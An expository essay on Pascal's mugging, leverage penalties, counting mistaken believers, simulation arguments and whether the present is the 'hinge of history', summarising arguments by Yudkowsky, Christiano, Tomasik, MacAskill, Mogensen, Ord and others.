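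The mugger replies that no evidence a human could receive is stronger than 10^(10^26) to one. So if seeing the sky open would persuade Yudkowsky to take the offer seriously, his probability must already be at least about 1 in 10^(10^26), and that chance of saving 3^^^3 lives is easily worth five dollars. Yudkowsky admits that his position is inconsistent, but says this is acceptable for someone with limited computing power. For example, a mathematician may give a theorem a 50% chance, then notice a lemma that makes it obvious and give the theorem and lemma together a 90% chance. But Yudkowsky insists that he would revise his prior only if he actually saw the sky open, not if he were asked to imagine it, because the probabilities of all the stories someone might ask him to imagine can't add up to more than 1.

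In 2017 Mennen argued that the comparison with the theorem supports the mugger. The mathematician only has to think of the lemma, without waiting for anything to happen. Someone who thinks about the open sky might likewise realise that seeing it would leave them with a one in 1,000 chance that the mugger was honest. If they think there is a one in 10^12 chance of seeing such a sky, their probability that the mugger is honest should already be at least 10^-15, so it can't be 1/3^^^3. A person who assigned a probability of 1/3^^^3 would have to think that the chance of ever being justified in raising it to 10^-15 was at most 10^15/3^^^3.

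Mennen also denies that probabilities have to be so low to sum to 1. Nobody can consider as many as 10^(10^26) separate hypotheses in a lifetime, so each hypothesis a person considers can have a probability of at least 1 in 10^(10^26). Even with infinitely many hypotheses, a simplicity prior sums to 1 without making 3^^^3 very improbable, because few numbers have such short descriptions.

A side bet also tests the leverage penalty. Suppose that after opening the sky, the mugger adds that if he is telling the truth about the 3^^^3 lives, some other unlikely claim is also true. Later, you can bet on that claim with someone else. Mennen thinks most people would treat the remark as evidence for the claim and accept odds they would have refused before. Someone who applies the penalty should ignore the remark, because it matters only if they have influence over 3^^^3 people.

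A defender could answer that the mugger might be exaggerating the number of lives and still know something about the other claim. This would explain why the bet might be attractive, but it gives no reason to treat 1/3^^^3 as anyone's real degree of belief. Mennen doubts that assigning this probability means anything in ordinary decisions beyond acting as if it were zero. He takes Yudkowsky's nervousness about paying at such odds as a sign that Yudkowsky's utility is bounded after all.

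These criticisms weaken the claim that people already have a leverage penalty more than the claim that they should adopt one. Someone could consistently accept the Muggle's beliefs about the sky, the physics and the side bet. Yudkowsky wants the penalty without those beliefs, but he can't achieve this consistently by revising the prior only after the event.

### Choosing a policy before the mugger arrives

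Mennen has a further objection that would apply even to a perfectly consistent reasoner. In the world of 3^^^3 copies of you, a Matrix Lord will kill nearly all of them unless the one copy he visits pays him. Mennen thinks you should choose the policy that looks best before you learn which copy you are. From that point of view, some copy is certain to meet the Matrix Lord, so a leverage penalty has no improbable coincidence to discount. The penalty therefore depends on reasoning from your own position after the mugger has appeared. This doesn't establish that anyone should pay, because of the rival worlds full of impostors.

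Two days after Mennen's first post, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that thinking about policies is a reason to refuse. Mowshowitz calls the leverage penalty "a crude hack". He thinks the chance that the man is a Matrix Lord is far higher than five in a googolplex, yet he would keep his money until the sky opened and then pay. He would refuse until then because a willingness to pay affects who asks. Real muggers carry guns rather than bananas because people hand over their wallets to someone with a gun. If people also handed them over to someone with a banana, some muggers would carry bananas.

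Before the sky opens, anyone could tell the mugger's story, and paying more for larger numbers gives people a reason to exaggerate. After it opens, lying for five dollars no longer makes sense, because the display would cost more than that and a man who can produce it has easier ways to get money. Mowshowitz objects to rewarding people for stating large numbers without any other support. He would still care more about saving 20,000 birds than 2,000 if he could check the figures.

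This is good advice about ordinary fraud, but it does not remove the problem for someone who adds up lives without limit. One commenter replied that a tiny chance of saving a googolplex of people outweighs all the losses in this world from attracting fraudsters. Mennen added that a person who valued 3^^^3 lives in proportion to their number would keep paying every impostor who turned up, and would look for more money when their own ran out.

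In response, Mowshowitz appealed to people in other worlds who reason as he does, including the people the mugger claims he can save. They can't all have the chance to save an enormous number of others, and it seems reasonable to him to cap the number they can expect to save this way at an average of about one life per person. He also said that before meeting the mugger, he had to consider an honest offer as improbable as its size requires. The cap is very close to Hanson's count of pivotal positions, so Mowshowitz relies on something like the penalty he set out to replace.

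### Whole universes and thought experiments

In his 2022 exchange with Soares, Christiano says a leverage penalty may be appropriate for arguing that one's own decisions are very unlikely to have a giant impact. But the proof in his post is about preferences between whole universes, where he thinks the penalty makes no sense. Counting pivotal positions gives no reason to think a universe of 3^^^3 happy people is improbable, since nobody in it need be pivotal for many others. It also doesn't help decide how much more that universe matters than a small one.

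Changing the probabilities also does not remove the inconsistency. Christiano's lottery X∞ is worse than itself for anyone with unbounded utilities who accepts dominance. A sufficiently strong penalty might guarantee that nobody faces X∞, but a person can still consider it and ask what they would prefer. Christiano objects that the penalty makes such outcomes impossible even in thought experiments, since the person has to say that they have no preferences about them.

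Soares answered that he was not enthusiastic about "artificial leverage penalties" that multiply a hypothesis's probability by 1/3^^^3. He hoped that a better account of how reasoners find themselves inside a universe would make extreme gambles improbable without a special rule. It might also show that the St Petersburg game is a confused idea, much as some philosophers reject the idea of a person physically identical to you but without experiences. In that case, the right response would be to reject the thought experiment and explain why.

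Christiano would excuse an inconsistent intuition if it reflected some deep reason why the problematic case can't arise. He doubts that this is true of his own intuition that doubling the size of the world is worth a 1% risk. He also thinks that a much weaker assumption than a leverage penalty can stop enormous stakes from dominating every decision. The assumption is that a universe large enough for someone to decide the fate of 3^^^3 people will also contain roughly 3^^^3 people who wrongly believe they are deciding it. Their wasted efforts would then be on the same scale as the value at stake.

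## Counting the people who wrongly believe they are pivotal

Christiano calls the people who wrongly believe they are pivotal "dreamers", and expects roughly as many of them as there are people at stake. Some dreamers believe in a pivotal event that does not exist. Others are right about the event but wrongly think they are taking part in it. Both kinds give up money, time or safety for nothing, and anyone who adds up value across the universe has to subtract those losses from what the real participants achieve.

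This approach doesn't change how we assess theories of physics. Pascal's Muggle could accept his colleague's theory of dark energy, and that it allows a future with a googolplex of people, and still ask how many others have the same reasons to think that such a future depends on them.

### Why the size of the universe cancels

Suppose the fate of N people turns on one event, and measure value so that a good life is worth 1. If the real participants act on their belief, the N people gain an average of a each, for a total of aN. For each person at stake there are k mistaken believers with the same evidence, so there are kN of them, and each loses c by acting. If everyone with this evidence acts, the total is

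aN − kN × c = N(a − kc)

The calculation leaves out the participants' own costs because there are so few participants. Acting is worthwhile if a is greater than kc. Increasing N makes the total gain or loss larger but cannot turn one into the other.

Let a be 0.01, so acting raises each person's chance of a good life by one percentage point. Let c be 1, so each mistaken believer sacrifices the equivalent of a whole life.

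| | k = 0.001 | k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the real participants | 0.01N | 0.01N |
| Loss from the mistaken believers | 0.001N | 0.1N |
| Total | Gain of 0.009N | Loss of 0.09N |
| Total if N is 10^50 | Gain of 9 × 10^47 | Loss of 9 × 10^48 |

Replacing 10^50 with 3^^^3 doesn't change either verdict. Assigning a lower probability to the whole universe doesn't change them either, because the gains and losses occur in the same universe.

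Ordinary evidence can make acting worthwhile by lowering k. Suppose k is 0.1, and the real participants see something that only one in 1,000 of the mistaken believers see. Among people who have seen it, k is 0.0001, and acting gains 0.0099N. A likelihood ratio of just over 10 to 1 would be enough, whereas the Muggle needed about a googol bits. Christiano concludes that the pivotal event will dominate the calculation only for someone with normal evidence that the present time is pivotal.

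A person who is almost certainly mistaken can still have good reason to act. With k at 0.001 and N at 10^50, there are 10^47 mistaken believers and a few real participants, yet the policy of acting is worth 9 × 10^47 lives. Tomasik (2016), in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, quotes Michael Vassar's remark that if you think you are Napoleon, and everyone else who thinks so is in a mental institution, you should still act like Napoleon, because your actions matter a lot if you are right. By Christiano's reasoning, this is good advice only if the patients don't lose too much by following it.

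The argument gives less protection against the man in the alley, because he asks for so little. If he is honest, paying saves everyone at stake, so a is 1. On Kosonen's malaria figures, five dollars is worth about 0.00125 of a life, so kc exceeds a only if k is above 800. Refusing is therefore justified only if there are more than 800 victims of false muggers for every person a real one could save. This is possible, since a universe can contain far more people than the mugger offers to save, but it requires many more dreamers than Christiano's rough equality implies.

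The argument also doesn't make expected values converge. Universes with larger and larger N can still contribute larger and larger gains or losses, as in Mennen's series of worlds that alternately favour paying and refusing. Christiano accepts this limitation. He thinks this kind of reasoning works when utilities are large but bounded, and that no reasoning works when they are unbounded.

### Whether mistaken believers must multiply

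N cancels only if the number of mistaken believers grows in proportion to the number of people at stake. Christiano says this involves a necessary relationship between moral value and agency, which he finds plausible but not obvious. The idea seems to be that most lives worth saving belong to beings who form beliefs and make decisions, and that some fixed share of such beings will wrongly believe they are pivotal.

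Vassar's factory farm is an exception, since pigs do not form beliefs about deciding the fate of the universe. A mugger could also specify that the people he creates will all know they are powerless. Yudkowsky considered this in the discussion of his 2007 post and answered that in any world where someone has and uses this kind of power, the vast majority of minds are "in leaves rather than roots". He meant that other people's choices affect them, but they do not control everyone else.

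Tomasik takes this to mean that a universe with room for 3^^^^3 people probably also has room for astronomical numbers of people who meet lying muggers, or who only dream or hallucinate a mugging. He makes the same point about the burning sky. For every Matrix Lord who really lets one person decide the fate of a googolplex people, there may be a great many who fake the offer for fun or to test their software. The number of people who see the sky open and are deceived would then also be proportional to a googolplex.

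The number of random errors grows in proportion to the population. Suppose one life in 10^100 includes a hallucination as vivid and coherent as the burning sky. There would probably be no such hallucinations among 10^80 lives, but among 3^^^3 lives there would be more than anyone could count. This is why Yudkowsky thinks that people on Earth can trust their evidence that they are early humans, but that almost everyone who believes they can help 3^^^3 people will be hallucinating.

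But such rare errors do not give a reason to refuse. In this example k is only 10^-100, so the person who sees the sky open should pay, although they are almost certainly hallucinating. Yudkowsky's victim also pays after applying the leverage penalty and updating on the evidence. Mistakes have to be common for k to be large enough to matter. Errors of reasoning could be that common, since it is much easier to follow a bad argument to the conclusion that one is pivotal than to hallucinate a burning sky.

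The number of deliberate deceptions might not grow in proportion to N. If the Matrix Lords want only 10^20 fake offers for their experiments, then increasing N from 10^50 to 10^100 lowers k from 10^-30 to 10^-80, and the larger universe strengthens the case for acting. There may also be an upper limit on k. In a discussion of *Are we so good to simulate*, a participant points out that running a brain takes about the same resources whether or not the mind is confused about its surroundings, and asks why a future civilisation would devote radically more resources to confused minds. If it would not, k is unlikely to be anywhere near 800.

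### Choosing for everyone or only for oneself

The calculation so far has evaluated a policy for everyone with the same evidence. A person who counts only the effects of their own act will object that they are not responsible for what the mistaken believers lose. But if they know what k is, this makes no difference. Suppose there is one pivotal person and kN mistaken believers, and someone with their evidence thinks they are equally likely to be any of them. Their chance of being pivotal is about 1/(kN), so the expected gain from acting is

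aN × 1/(kN) = a/k

They should act if a/k is greater than c, or equivalently, if a is greater than kc. If a is 0.01 and k is 0.1, they can expect a gain of 0.1 for a loss of 1. If k is 0.001 instead, the expected gain is 10.

The two methods can disagree when k is uncertain. Suppose there is a 99% chance that k is 0.1 and a 1% chance that there are no mistaken believers. Acting is still a bad policy, because its expected gain is 0.01N and its expected loss is 0.099N. But a person who counts only their own effect, and remains 1% confident that nobody with their evidence is mistaken, has at least a 1% chance of producing 0.01N. This is worth 0.0001N, which is more than the cost of 1 whenever N is above 10,000, so their decision again depends on the size of the universe.

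That person's reasoning matches SSA if the class of observers contains only people with their evidence. SIA gives the same result as the policy calculation, because it gives very little weight to a universe in which only one person has this evidence. So Christiano's argument works only if people should either choose as if deciding for everyone with their evidence or favour hypotheses on which more people share it. Otherwise, enormous stakes dominate the expected-value calculation even if there is only a small chance that mistaken believers are rare.

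### A larger future and more simulations of the present

Tomasik applies similar reasoning to charity. Many people who want to do as much good as possible think almost all the value of their actions lies in effects on the very long-term future, because so many beings may live then. But a future civilisation with vast computing power could also run ancestor simulations. These are computer recreations of an earlier civilisation, with conscious inhabitants who believe they live in the original.

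People in a simulation that ends after a few decades can't shape the next billion years, but they can still help those around them. A larger future has room for more of these simulations. If someone on Earth and their simulated counterparts all make the same choice, a decision to help in the short term does good once for each of them, and their number can grow as fast as the stakes of the long-term future.

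His model measures experience in years of typical human life. Let N be the total experience that an average civilisation's computers will produce, and E the near-term experience on one planet. Let F be the share of N that goes to simulating planets whose inhabitants are about to expand into space. Each real planet then corresponds to NF years of simulated experience, so the value of short-term help is proportional to E + NF.

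Work aimed at the far future succeeds only on the real planet. Its value is proportional to NTD, where T is how much more it matters to influence a year of future experience than a year of present experience, and D is a discount for the difficulty of having a lasting influence. The value of long-term work relative to short-term work is therefore

NTD/(E + NF) = TD/(E/N + F)

As the future gets larger, E/N shrinks towards zero and the ratio approaches TD/F. Once the ratio is close to TD/F, making the future even larger adds almost nothing to the advantage of long-term work.

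| Quantity | Estimate | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| T | 10^4 | An expected 0.01% of future experience may be 10^8 times as intense as ours |
| D | 10^-3 | A factor of 0.1 because it is hard to know which actions will help, and 0.01 because later generations may undo them |
| F | 10^-6 | About 10^-4 of future experience may go to ancestor simulations, and 1% of that to the period before space settlement |

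He estimates the factor of 0.1 in D by comparing how often an action would do good with how often it would do harm. He might be 75% confident that an action will reduce wild-animal populations in the short run, which is 50 points more than the chance that it will increase them. On many questions about the far future, he would be only about 53% confident of doing good, a margin of 6 points.

With these estimates, long-term work is still 10^7 times as valuable as short-term work. If E/N is 10^-30 and nobody ever ran such simulations, the ratio would be 10^31, so the simulations reduce it by a factor of 10^24. In the earlier formula, a is TD, or 10, and kc is F, or 10^-6. The short-term good that simulated people give up is much smaller than what the people on the real planet can achieve.

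Tomasik puts little trust in the exact figures and notes that other inputs could bring the ratio below 1. He favours a mix of short-term work, long-term work and research into the question, though he thinks someone who strictly maximises expected value might do mostly long-term work.

### How much of the future would simulate the past

The result depends heavily on F, and 10^-6 may be far too high. One reader objected that if the future contains 10^30 times as much value as this century, most simulated experience will probably also be set in the far future. If F were 10^-20, long-term work would be 10^21 times as valuable as short-term work.

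Tomasik thinks it unreasonable to be confident that F is so small. Most programs on today's computers finish quickly, and most companies do not last long, so he expects most simulations to be short too. The inhabitants of a long simulation might also run short ones. He concedes that a civilisation with enormous computing power could run every simulation it wanted with a tiny fraction of its resources. But a few civilisations might value recreating the past for its own sake, and he guesses that this would keep F above about 10^-15 or 10^-20. Even at 10^-15, the far future would be 10^16 times as important.

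Doubt about whether anyone will run these simulations matters less, at least for someone who counts all their copies. If F has a 1% chance of being 10^-6 and is otherwise zero, the expected value of short-term help falls by a factor of about 100 and the ratio rises to 10^9. But for someone who counts only a single copy, a 1% chance that nobody runs simulations is enough to make long-term work at least 10^29 times as valuable as short-term help. Defenders of long-term work have made this argument, and Tomasik answers that a person's reasoning determines what all their copies do.

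The effect of an action also depends on how the simulators respond. Suppose people try to reduce wild animal suffering by leaving animals less habitat. If simulating animals takes most of a simulation's computing power, the simulators could use the savings to simulate more planets, and total suffering might hardly change. And someone who thinks that a second copy of an experience adds little value will also think that repeating a good deed across many nearly identical simulations adds little.

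### Whether we should expect to be simulated

These estimates assume that people can infer their chance of being simulated from the number of simulated people. Bostrom argued in 2003 that if simulated people with experiences like ours greatly outnumber unsimulated ones, we are probably simulated. He put the probability that they do at roughly one third. It is hard to see how anyone inside a simulation could find out how many people live outside it.

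Thomas (2024), in *Simulation Expectation*, defends a stronger conclusion with a weaker premise. It is enough that the expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people is high, supposing that we ourselves are not simulated. For example, suppose that if we are not simulated, there is a 90% chance that no simulated people exist and a 10% chance that there are 100 for every real person. The expected ratio is 10. The argument then compares three possibilities:

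- No simulated people exist, and we are real. This is nine times as probable as the existence of simulated people while we are real.
- Simulated people exist, and we are real. Give this a weight of 1.
- Simulated people exist, and we are among them. This has a weight of 100, because there are 100 of them for every real person.

The odds that we are simulated are therefore 100 to 10, or 10 to 1, even though simulations started out improbable. A small chance of an enormous number of simulations would raise the odds much further.

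The philosopher Joe Carlsmith objects that this reasoning holds the wrong thing fixed. He agrees that being simulated in a world full of simulations should be far more probable than being real in one. But a person can satisfy this requirement by greatly lowering their credence that they are real in such a world. In the example, they could keep 90% of their credence on a world without simulations and divide the remaining 10% in a ratio of 100 to 1 between being simulated and being real in a world with simulations. Their chance of being simulated would then be about 9.9%, not 91%.

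Thomas also has to decide who counts as having the same evidence. The class must be narrow enough to reflect all the relevant evidence but broad enough to contain many simulated people. We seem to know that the universe is more than 10 billion years old and was mostly lifeless for much of that time. Few simulators would go to the trouble of creating such a universe when they could create only the appearance of one. So few simulated people share our evidence if it includes the universe's actual history, but many may share it if it includes only how things look.

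Carlsmith gives an extreme example of this using the books on his shelf. Suppose future historians can recreate this century in general but have no record of which books he owned. None of their simulated people will see exactly those books, so he might conclude that he is not simulated. He thinks this argument is too easy, because before seeing any books he would have had no more reason to expect that collection in the real world than in a simulation. If there is one real Earth and nine simulated ones, he should think there is at most a 10% chance that he is on the real one. By the same reasoning, a trivial difference between the mugger's victims should not reduce k to zero.

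Finding a laboratory full of simulations might be evidence that we are real. Thomas describes a real world that creates 100 simulated worlds, each of which creates 100 more. About 99% of these 10,101 worlds contain no simulations, so a simulated person would rarely find simulations running. The right conclusion for someone who does find them depends on whether that person knows that the machines contain conscious people or only sees that they appear to.

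Carlsmith also worries that simulation arguments can produce a Pascal's mugging about beliefs. Suppose all the evidence suggests that simulations are impossible. Someone can still imagine an advanced civilisation that runs an enormous number of simulated worlds in which everyone sees this same evidence. If people give a hypothesis more weight because it contains more observers like themselves, enough simulated observers can outweigh any scientific evidence. Christiano's argument has a similar problem, because its count of mistaken believers has no obvious upper limit. A hypothesis with a probability of 10^-20 on which k is 10^100 would raise the expected value of k to at least 10^80. That would rule out nearly any sacrifice for the sake of the N people, however strong the ordinary evidence.

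### The danger of a class one can never leave

In his 2013 post, Yudkowsky warns against counting mistaken believers in a way that no evidence can correct. Someone working to prevent a catastrophe might be told to think of themselves as one of the many deluded people who believe they are important. If they accept this, they will treat each new reason to think their work matters as another symptom of delusion. This person, whom Yudkowsky calls a permanent Muggle, accepts a low starting probability, such as one in a million, without question but doubts all the evidence that could raise it.

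If they were consistent, they would also have to doubt that they live on the early Earth. Yudkowsky also doesn't believe that only people who can't tell themselves apart from crackpots can save the world.

Christiano's argument avoids this problem if we count only people with the same evidence and recount when new evidence arrives. Suppose that of every million people who believe they have found a way to prevent a disaster, one is right. That person makes a risky prediction, and it comes true. If one in 1,000 of the others would also see a prediction like this come true, about 1,000 mistaken believers remain for each person who is right.

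But the count must also include people who wrongly think they passed the test. If one in ten of the deluded would misread a failure as a success, about 100,000 remain. A test that other people can check is therefore much better evidence than a feeling of having thought carefully, which most of the deluded share. The difference between 1,000 and 100,000 mistaken believers may determine whether a costly project is worth pursuing.

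## Whether people alive now are unusually influential

The hinge of history hypothesis holds that people alive now are among the most influential who will ever live. Like the mugger's story, it implies that an enormous future depends on what a few people do. But the evidence for it comes from history and technology rather than a stranger's word, and its stakes are on the scale of the cosmos, far smaller than the numbers a mugger could name.

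The name comes from Parfit, who wrote in 2011 that "We live during the hinge of history." He thought that if people act wisely over the next few centuries, humanity will survive its most dangerous period and could then spread through the galaxy. In a 2015 talk he added that there may be no other intelligent life in the observable universe, which could make this the most critical period in the universe's history as well.

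Parfit gave little argument for the claim. *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill 2020) describes two views that would support it. On the "time of perils" view, whose name comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, humanity can now destroy itself but will later become much safer, because it grows wiser or settles other planets. On the "value lock-in" view, which MacAskill associates with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, a coming technology will let whoever controls it fix the values that govern the rest of history. The technology they have in mind is artificial intelligence more capable than people.

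MacAskill asks whether people who care about the distant future should spend their money now or save it. At a real return of 5% a year, savings grow 17,000-fold in 200 years. He therefore defines the influence of a time as the expected good someone can do then by spending a unit of resources directly instead of investing it.

Influence in this sense is different from being pivotal. A hunter-gatherer may have made a choice that shaped all of later history, but had little influence if they had no way of knowing it. Someone who knew in 1910 what Hitler would do, and could have talked him out of politics, would have had great influence even if they did nothing.

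### A very low prior

MacAskill bases the prior on the self-sampling assumption (SSA), taking everyone who ever lives as the class of observers. If n people ever live, the prior probability of being among the m most influential is m/n. By the same rule, someone in Scotland has a prior probability of 100 in 5.4 million of being one of the 100 funniest people there.

The Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, or 10 million centuries. With only a billion people in each century, there would be 10^16 people. If humanity also settled 0.1% of the stars in the Milky Way on the same scale, there would be 10^24. A person's prior probability of being among the million most influential people would then be one in 10^18. If only 10^14 people are still to come, it is one in 10^8.

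Raising the probability from one in 10^8 to one in 10 requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10 million to 1. MacAskill points out that a randomised trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance provides a ratio of around 3, and that statisticians call a ratio of 100 "decisive". The case that people alive now are unusually influential consists of informal arguments about the future, which few outside critics have examined. He sees no reason to give these arguments 3 million times the weight of such a trial.

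The ratio of 10 million to 1 does not have to come from a single argument, however. Thirteen independent pieces of evidence, each with a ratio of 3.5, would together give about 12 million to 1, and four with a ratio of 100 each would give 100 million to 1.

Arguments about one's own time are rarely independent, since the same bias can make all of them look strong. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, an earlier version of the paper, MacAskill (2019) suggests a way to limit their combined weight. Suppose people at the most influential time would certainly have what looks like strong evidence of it, and so would people in one ordinary century out of a hundred. All the evidence together can then multiply the odds by at most 100, however many arguments it contains. It would raise a prior of one in 100,000 only to about one in 1,000.

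MacAskill thinks 1% is a conservative figure. People alive during the rise of Christianity, the Reformation, the Industrial Revolution or the world wars could all have thought that the future depended on them. Li Si, who advised the ruler of Qin in ancient China, urged him to conquer his rivals because this was "the one moment in ten thousand ages". But nobody during the Reformation had evidence of weapons that might kill everyone. If we count only centuries with evidence like ours, the figure could be well below 1%, and the limit would be correspondingly higher.

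Ordinary evidence can sometimes overcome a very low prior. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a prior of about one in 10^68, yet one look at the cards is enough to establish it. MacAskill replies that the hinge hypothesis is "fishy" as well as improbable. If someone deals a pack in perfect order, the natural conclusion is that nobody shuffled it. Likewise, he argues, people who reason their way to the conclusion that they live at the most important time ever are more likely to have made a mistake than to be right. Present events are easier to notice than past or future ones, and people who want more work on preventing extinction, including MacAskill himself, have a motive to exaggerate the danger.

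In 2019 he put his credence that this is the most influential century at 0.1% to 1%, and called that range "very made-up and very unstable".

### The trend so far

Another of MacAskill's arguments does not depend on the prior. He thinks influence has risen throughout history, mainly because knowledge has grown, and that it should keep rising. A well-educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that mice grew out of piles of straw. They could have done nothing about an asteroid and had no idea how long humanity might last. Most people at the time also accepted slavery and torture. MacAskill would want someone in 1600 to pass their money on to us rather than try to improve the distant future themselves.

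The comparison with 1920 or 1970 is closer, but he thinks it leads to the same conclusion. Scientists developed the idea of nuclear winter only in the 1980s, and the ethics of population size became a serious field only after Parfit's 1984 book. If our successors will likewise know much more than we do, we should pass resources on to them. For example, if we have a 60% chance of using some money well and they have an 80% chance, letting them decide is worth giving up as much as a fifth of the value at stake.

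MacAskill accepts that some features of the present suggest it is unusually influential. All of humanity lives on one planet, so a single disaster could reach everyone, and one person or group can influence a large share of civilisation. Economic growth is also unusually fast. If the world economy grew by only 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would produce 10^19 times today's output for every atom in the galaxy. Fast growth can therefore last for only a small part of a long history, and people are more likely to discover whatever technology turns out to be decisive during that period.

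He regards this as the strongest argument for the hinge. Anyone who thinks there is a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of fast growth should think it at least 10% likely that we live within the most influential 10,000 years. Ten thousand years is 1/100,000 of a billion years, so this argument alone raises the probability by a factor of 10,000. It is as informal as the others, which suggests that the comparison with a randomised trial understates how much a general argument can change a probability.

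But the argument doesn't single out the present century. If we spread the 10% evenly over 10,000 years, each century gets 0.1%, the bottom of MacAskill's range. Someone deciding whether to save for the year 2300 needs a reason to think the present is more influential than 2300, when humanity may well still live on one planet.

### Mogensen's objections

The philosopher Andreas Mogensen thinks neither argument succeeds. In *The hinge of history hypothesis* (2022), he objects that MacAskill is addressing a different claim from Parfit's. For Parfit, the hinge is a time when humanity's survival is in doubt. In MacAskill's version, an astronomical number of people *will* live, so anyone who knew it was true would have no reason to worry about extinction this century.

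A natural repair is to claim only that the *expected* number of future people is astronomical, but this greatly changes the prior. Let N be the number of present and future people, in millions. The probability of being among the million most influential of them is the expected value of 1/N, which can be far larger than 1 divided by the expected value of N. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last and a 90% chance that N corresponds to 10^24 people. The expected population is still close to 10^24, but the 10% chance of a short future contributes 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about one in 77,000, to the prior. That is 13 orders of magnitude higher than MacAskill's one in 10^18.

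But almost all of this probability comes from the possibility that humanity's future is short. If we assume that humanity will survive, the prior is again one in 10^18. The repair therefore makes it easier to believe that we are unusually influential, but not that we are unusually influential *and* will have 10^24 successors.

Mogensen's main objection to the argument from history concerns the distinction between spending and investing. Earlier people can affect later ones but not the reverse, so the claim that influence rises over time is surprising. It is plausible only if effects that work through later people's resources and goals count as investment rather than direct influence. MacAskill counts time spent increasing the number of altruists as investment, yet treats shaping a society's values through its religious institutions as a possible case of direct influence. Mogensen can't find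 a principle behind this difference. Counting everything done for the sake of the distant future as investment would not help, because MacAskill is asking which kind of action does most for the distant future.

The trend may also be the wrong thing to measure. Suppose a unit of money spent directly did 1 unit of good in 1600 and does 100 now, and that investing it did equal good at each date. Influence would have risen a hundredfold, but saving would never have been better than spending. To support saving, MacAskill would need to compare spending with investing at each date, but he compares only direct spending across dates.

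### What being early already explains

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argues that if humanity has a vast future, we are extremely early in it, whether or not we are influential. Most of the improbability in MacAskill's prior may therefore come from how early we live, which we already know. Suppose 10^24 people will live, 10^11 have lived so far, and 10^10 of them belong to the most influential century. The chance of being among the first 10^11 is one in 10^13. Given that, the chance of living in the influential century is one in 10.

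So a person who accepts that they are early has already accepted nearly all of the improbability. Yudkowsky similarly argued that looking around a room can overcome a prior of 10^-68. Shlegeris adds that a hinge would plausibly come early, because a small population on one planet can die out, whereas people scattered among distant galaxies could not all be killed by the same event. He concludes that MacAskill's prior is mostly a reason to doubt that we are early, perhaps because the future is short or we live in a simulation.

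Shlegeris also thinks the prior undermines MacAskill's advice to save. If money can grow for thousands of years, early people can do far more good by investing than almost anyone later, which would also make them exceptionally important.

MacAskill agrees that early people may have more influence but prefers to treat this as evidence rather than build it into the prior. He notes that having more people after you matters little by itself, because the first person who ever lives has only twice as many successors as the person in the middle. Being early also doesn't distinguish us from people in the next few centuries, who will be almost as early.

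### Priors that favour early times

In the comments on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, Ord disputes the prior. Extinction and value lock-in can each happen only once, so an early occurrence rules out a later one. This is a reason to expect the decisive event early rather than treat all centuries as equally likely to contain it.

Ord starts from a rule by the mathematician Laplace. Suppose an event has the same unknown chance of happening in every period, and every chance from 0 to 1 is equally plausible at first. If n periods pass without the event, its chance in the next period is

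1/(n + 2)

*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, which gives a chance of one in 2,002 this century. But Ord thinks we should measure history in lives rather than years. About a twentieth of all people who have ever lived are alive now, so the chance is about 5%. Ord's preferred variant, which gives more weight to chances near 0 and 1, halves this to 2.5%. Both figures are thousands of times higher than the one in 100,000 MacAskill used in the post, and modest evidence could raise the chance above 10%.

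MacAskill replied that the rule gives silly answers to similar questions. The first person ever to live would have to assign a 50% chance to being the strongest person ever, even if they knew that billions would follow. The rule's probabilities also don't sum to 1. If only three people ever live, the rule gives a ½ + ½ × ⅓ + ½ × ⅔ × ¼ = ¾ chance that one of them is the most influential person, though one of them must be.

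Ord answered that the rule is only for events that can prevent later ones, not for every superlative. The missing quarter is not a mistake for such an event, because the event might not happen in any of the three lifetimes. Ord also objected that MacAskill's prior makes extinction or lock-in in the next century almost impossible before anyone looks at the evidence.

Even so, Ord's prior supports only part of what believers in a vast future argue. Under a closely related rule, the chance that we are in the first x% of all people is x%. With 10^11 people so far, there is a 1 in 10 chance that the total will exceed 10^12, a 1 in 100 chance that it will exceed 10^13, and so on. Each tenfold increase adds the same amount to the expected total, so the expected total is infinite if there is no limit on the number of people. But if there can be at most 10^24 people, the expected total is only about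 3 trillion, or 31 times the number so far. Someone who uses this rule can readily believe that something decisive will happen soon, but needs other evidence to believe that an astronomical future depends on it.

Another participant suggested averaging over several simple patterns, in which influence stays level, rises, falls or has a single peak. Assuming a big future and allowing for causes coming before their effects, the participant estimated a more than 50% chance that the most influential moment was in the past and a 2% chance that it falls in the next 10 centuries, an average of 0.2% a century, which is within MacAskill's range.

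### The doomsday argument, rung twice

If we are unlikely to be so important, the future may be short. *Doomsday rings twice* (Mogensen, 2019) develops this idea into an argument for expecting extinction. A person's importance here is the largest expected difference that any action open to them would make to the value of human history, whether or not they take that action or succeed.

Mogensen's argument adapts an older one by Brandon Carter and John Leslie. By Mogensen's figure, about 60 billion people were born before us, and a person drawn at random is more likely to be born that early in the order if few people ever live. Mogensen ranks people by importance instead of birth order. Suppose 10 billion people live through the time of perils and nobody after them is as important.

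| | Humanity dies out soon | Humanity survives |
|---|---|---|
| People who ever live | 100 billion | 100 trillion |
| Credence at first | 5% | 95% |
| Share of people as important as we are | 10% | 0.01% |
| Credence after learning that we are this important | 98% | 2% |

Under SSA, our importance is 1,000 times more probable if humanity dies out soon than if it survives. This shifts the odds from 19 to 1 in favour of survival to more than 50 to 1 against it.

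The usual reply to the older argument appeals to SIA, which multiplies the odds of the larger population by 1,000 and so cancels the shift. Mogensen argues that this reply works only once. A person knows "I am here now", and exactly one person occupies that place and time under either hypothesis. Under SSA, a random person is 1,000 times as likely to be that person if only 100 billion people ever live, which cancels the factor of 1,000 that SIA gave to survival. Knowing "I am here now" also implies that the person was born before anyone who exists only if humanity survives, so their birth rank is no further evidence. Their importance is separate evidence, and Mogensen concludes that it shifts the odds against survival again, with nothing left to offset it.

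One possible objection uses Mogensen's own numbers. Someone who knows "I am here now" can already infer that they are among the 100 billion people who exist on either hypothesis. Ten billion of those people live through the time of perils, whether or not trillions come later. The chance that a member of this group is one of the important people is therefore 1 in 10 on both hypotheses, so learning that one is important favours neither. As in Shlegeris's calculation, being early accounts for the improbability. For someone who accepts SSA without SIA, the shift remains, but the original doomsday argument would already have produced it.

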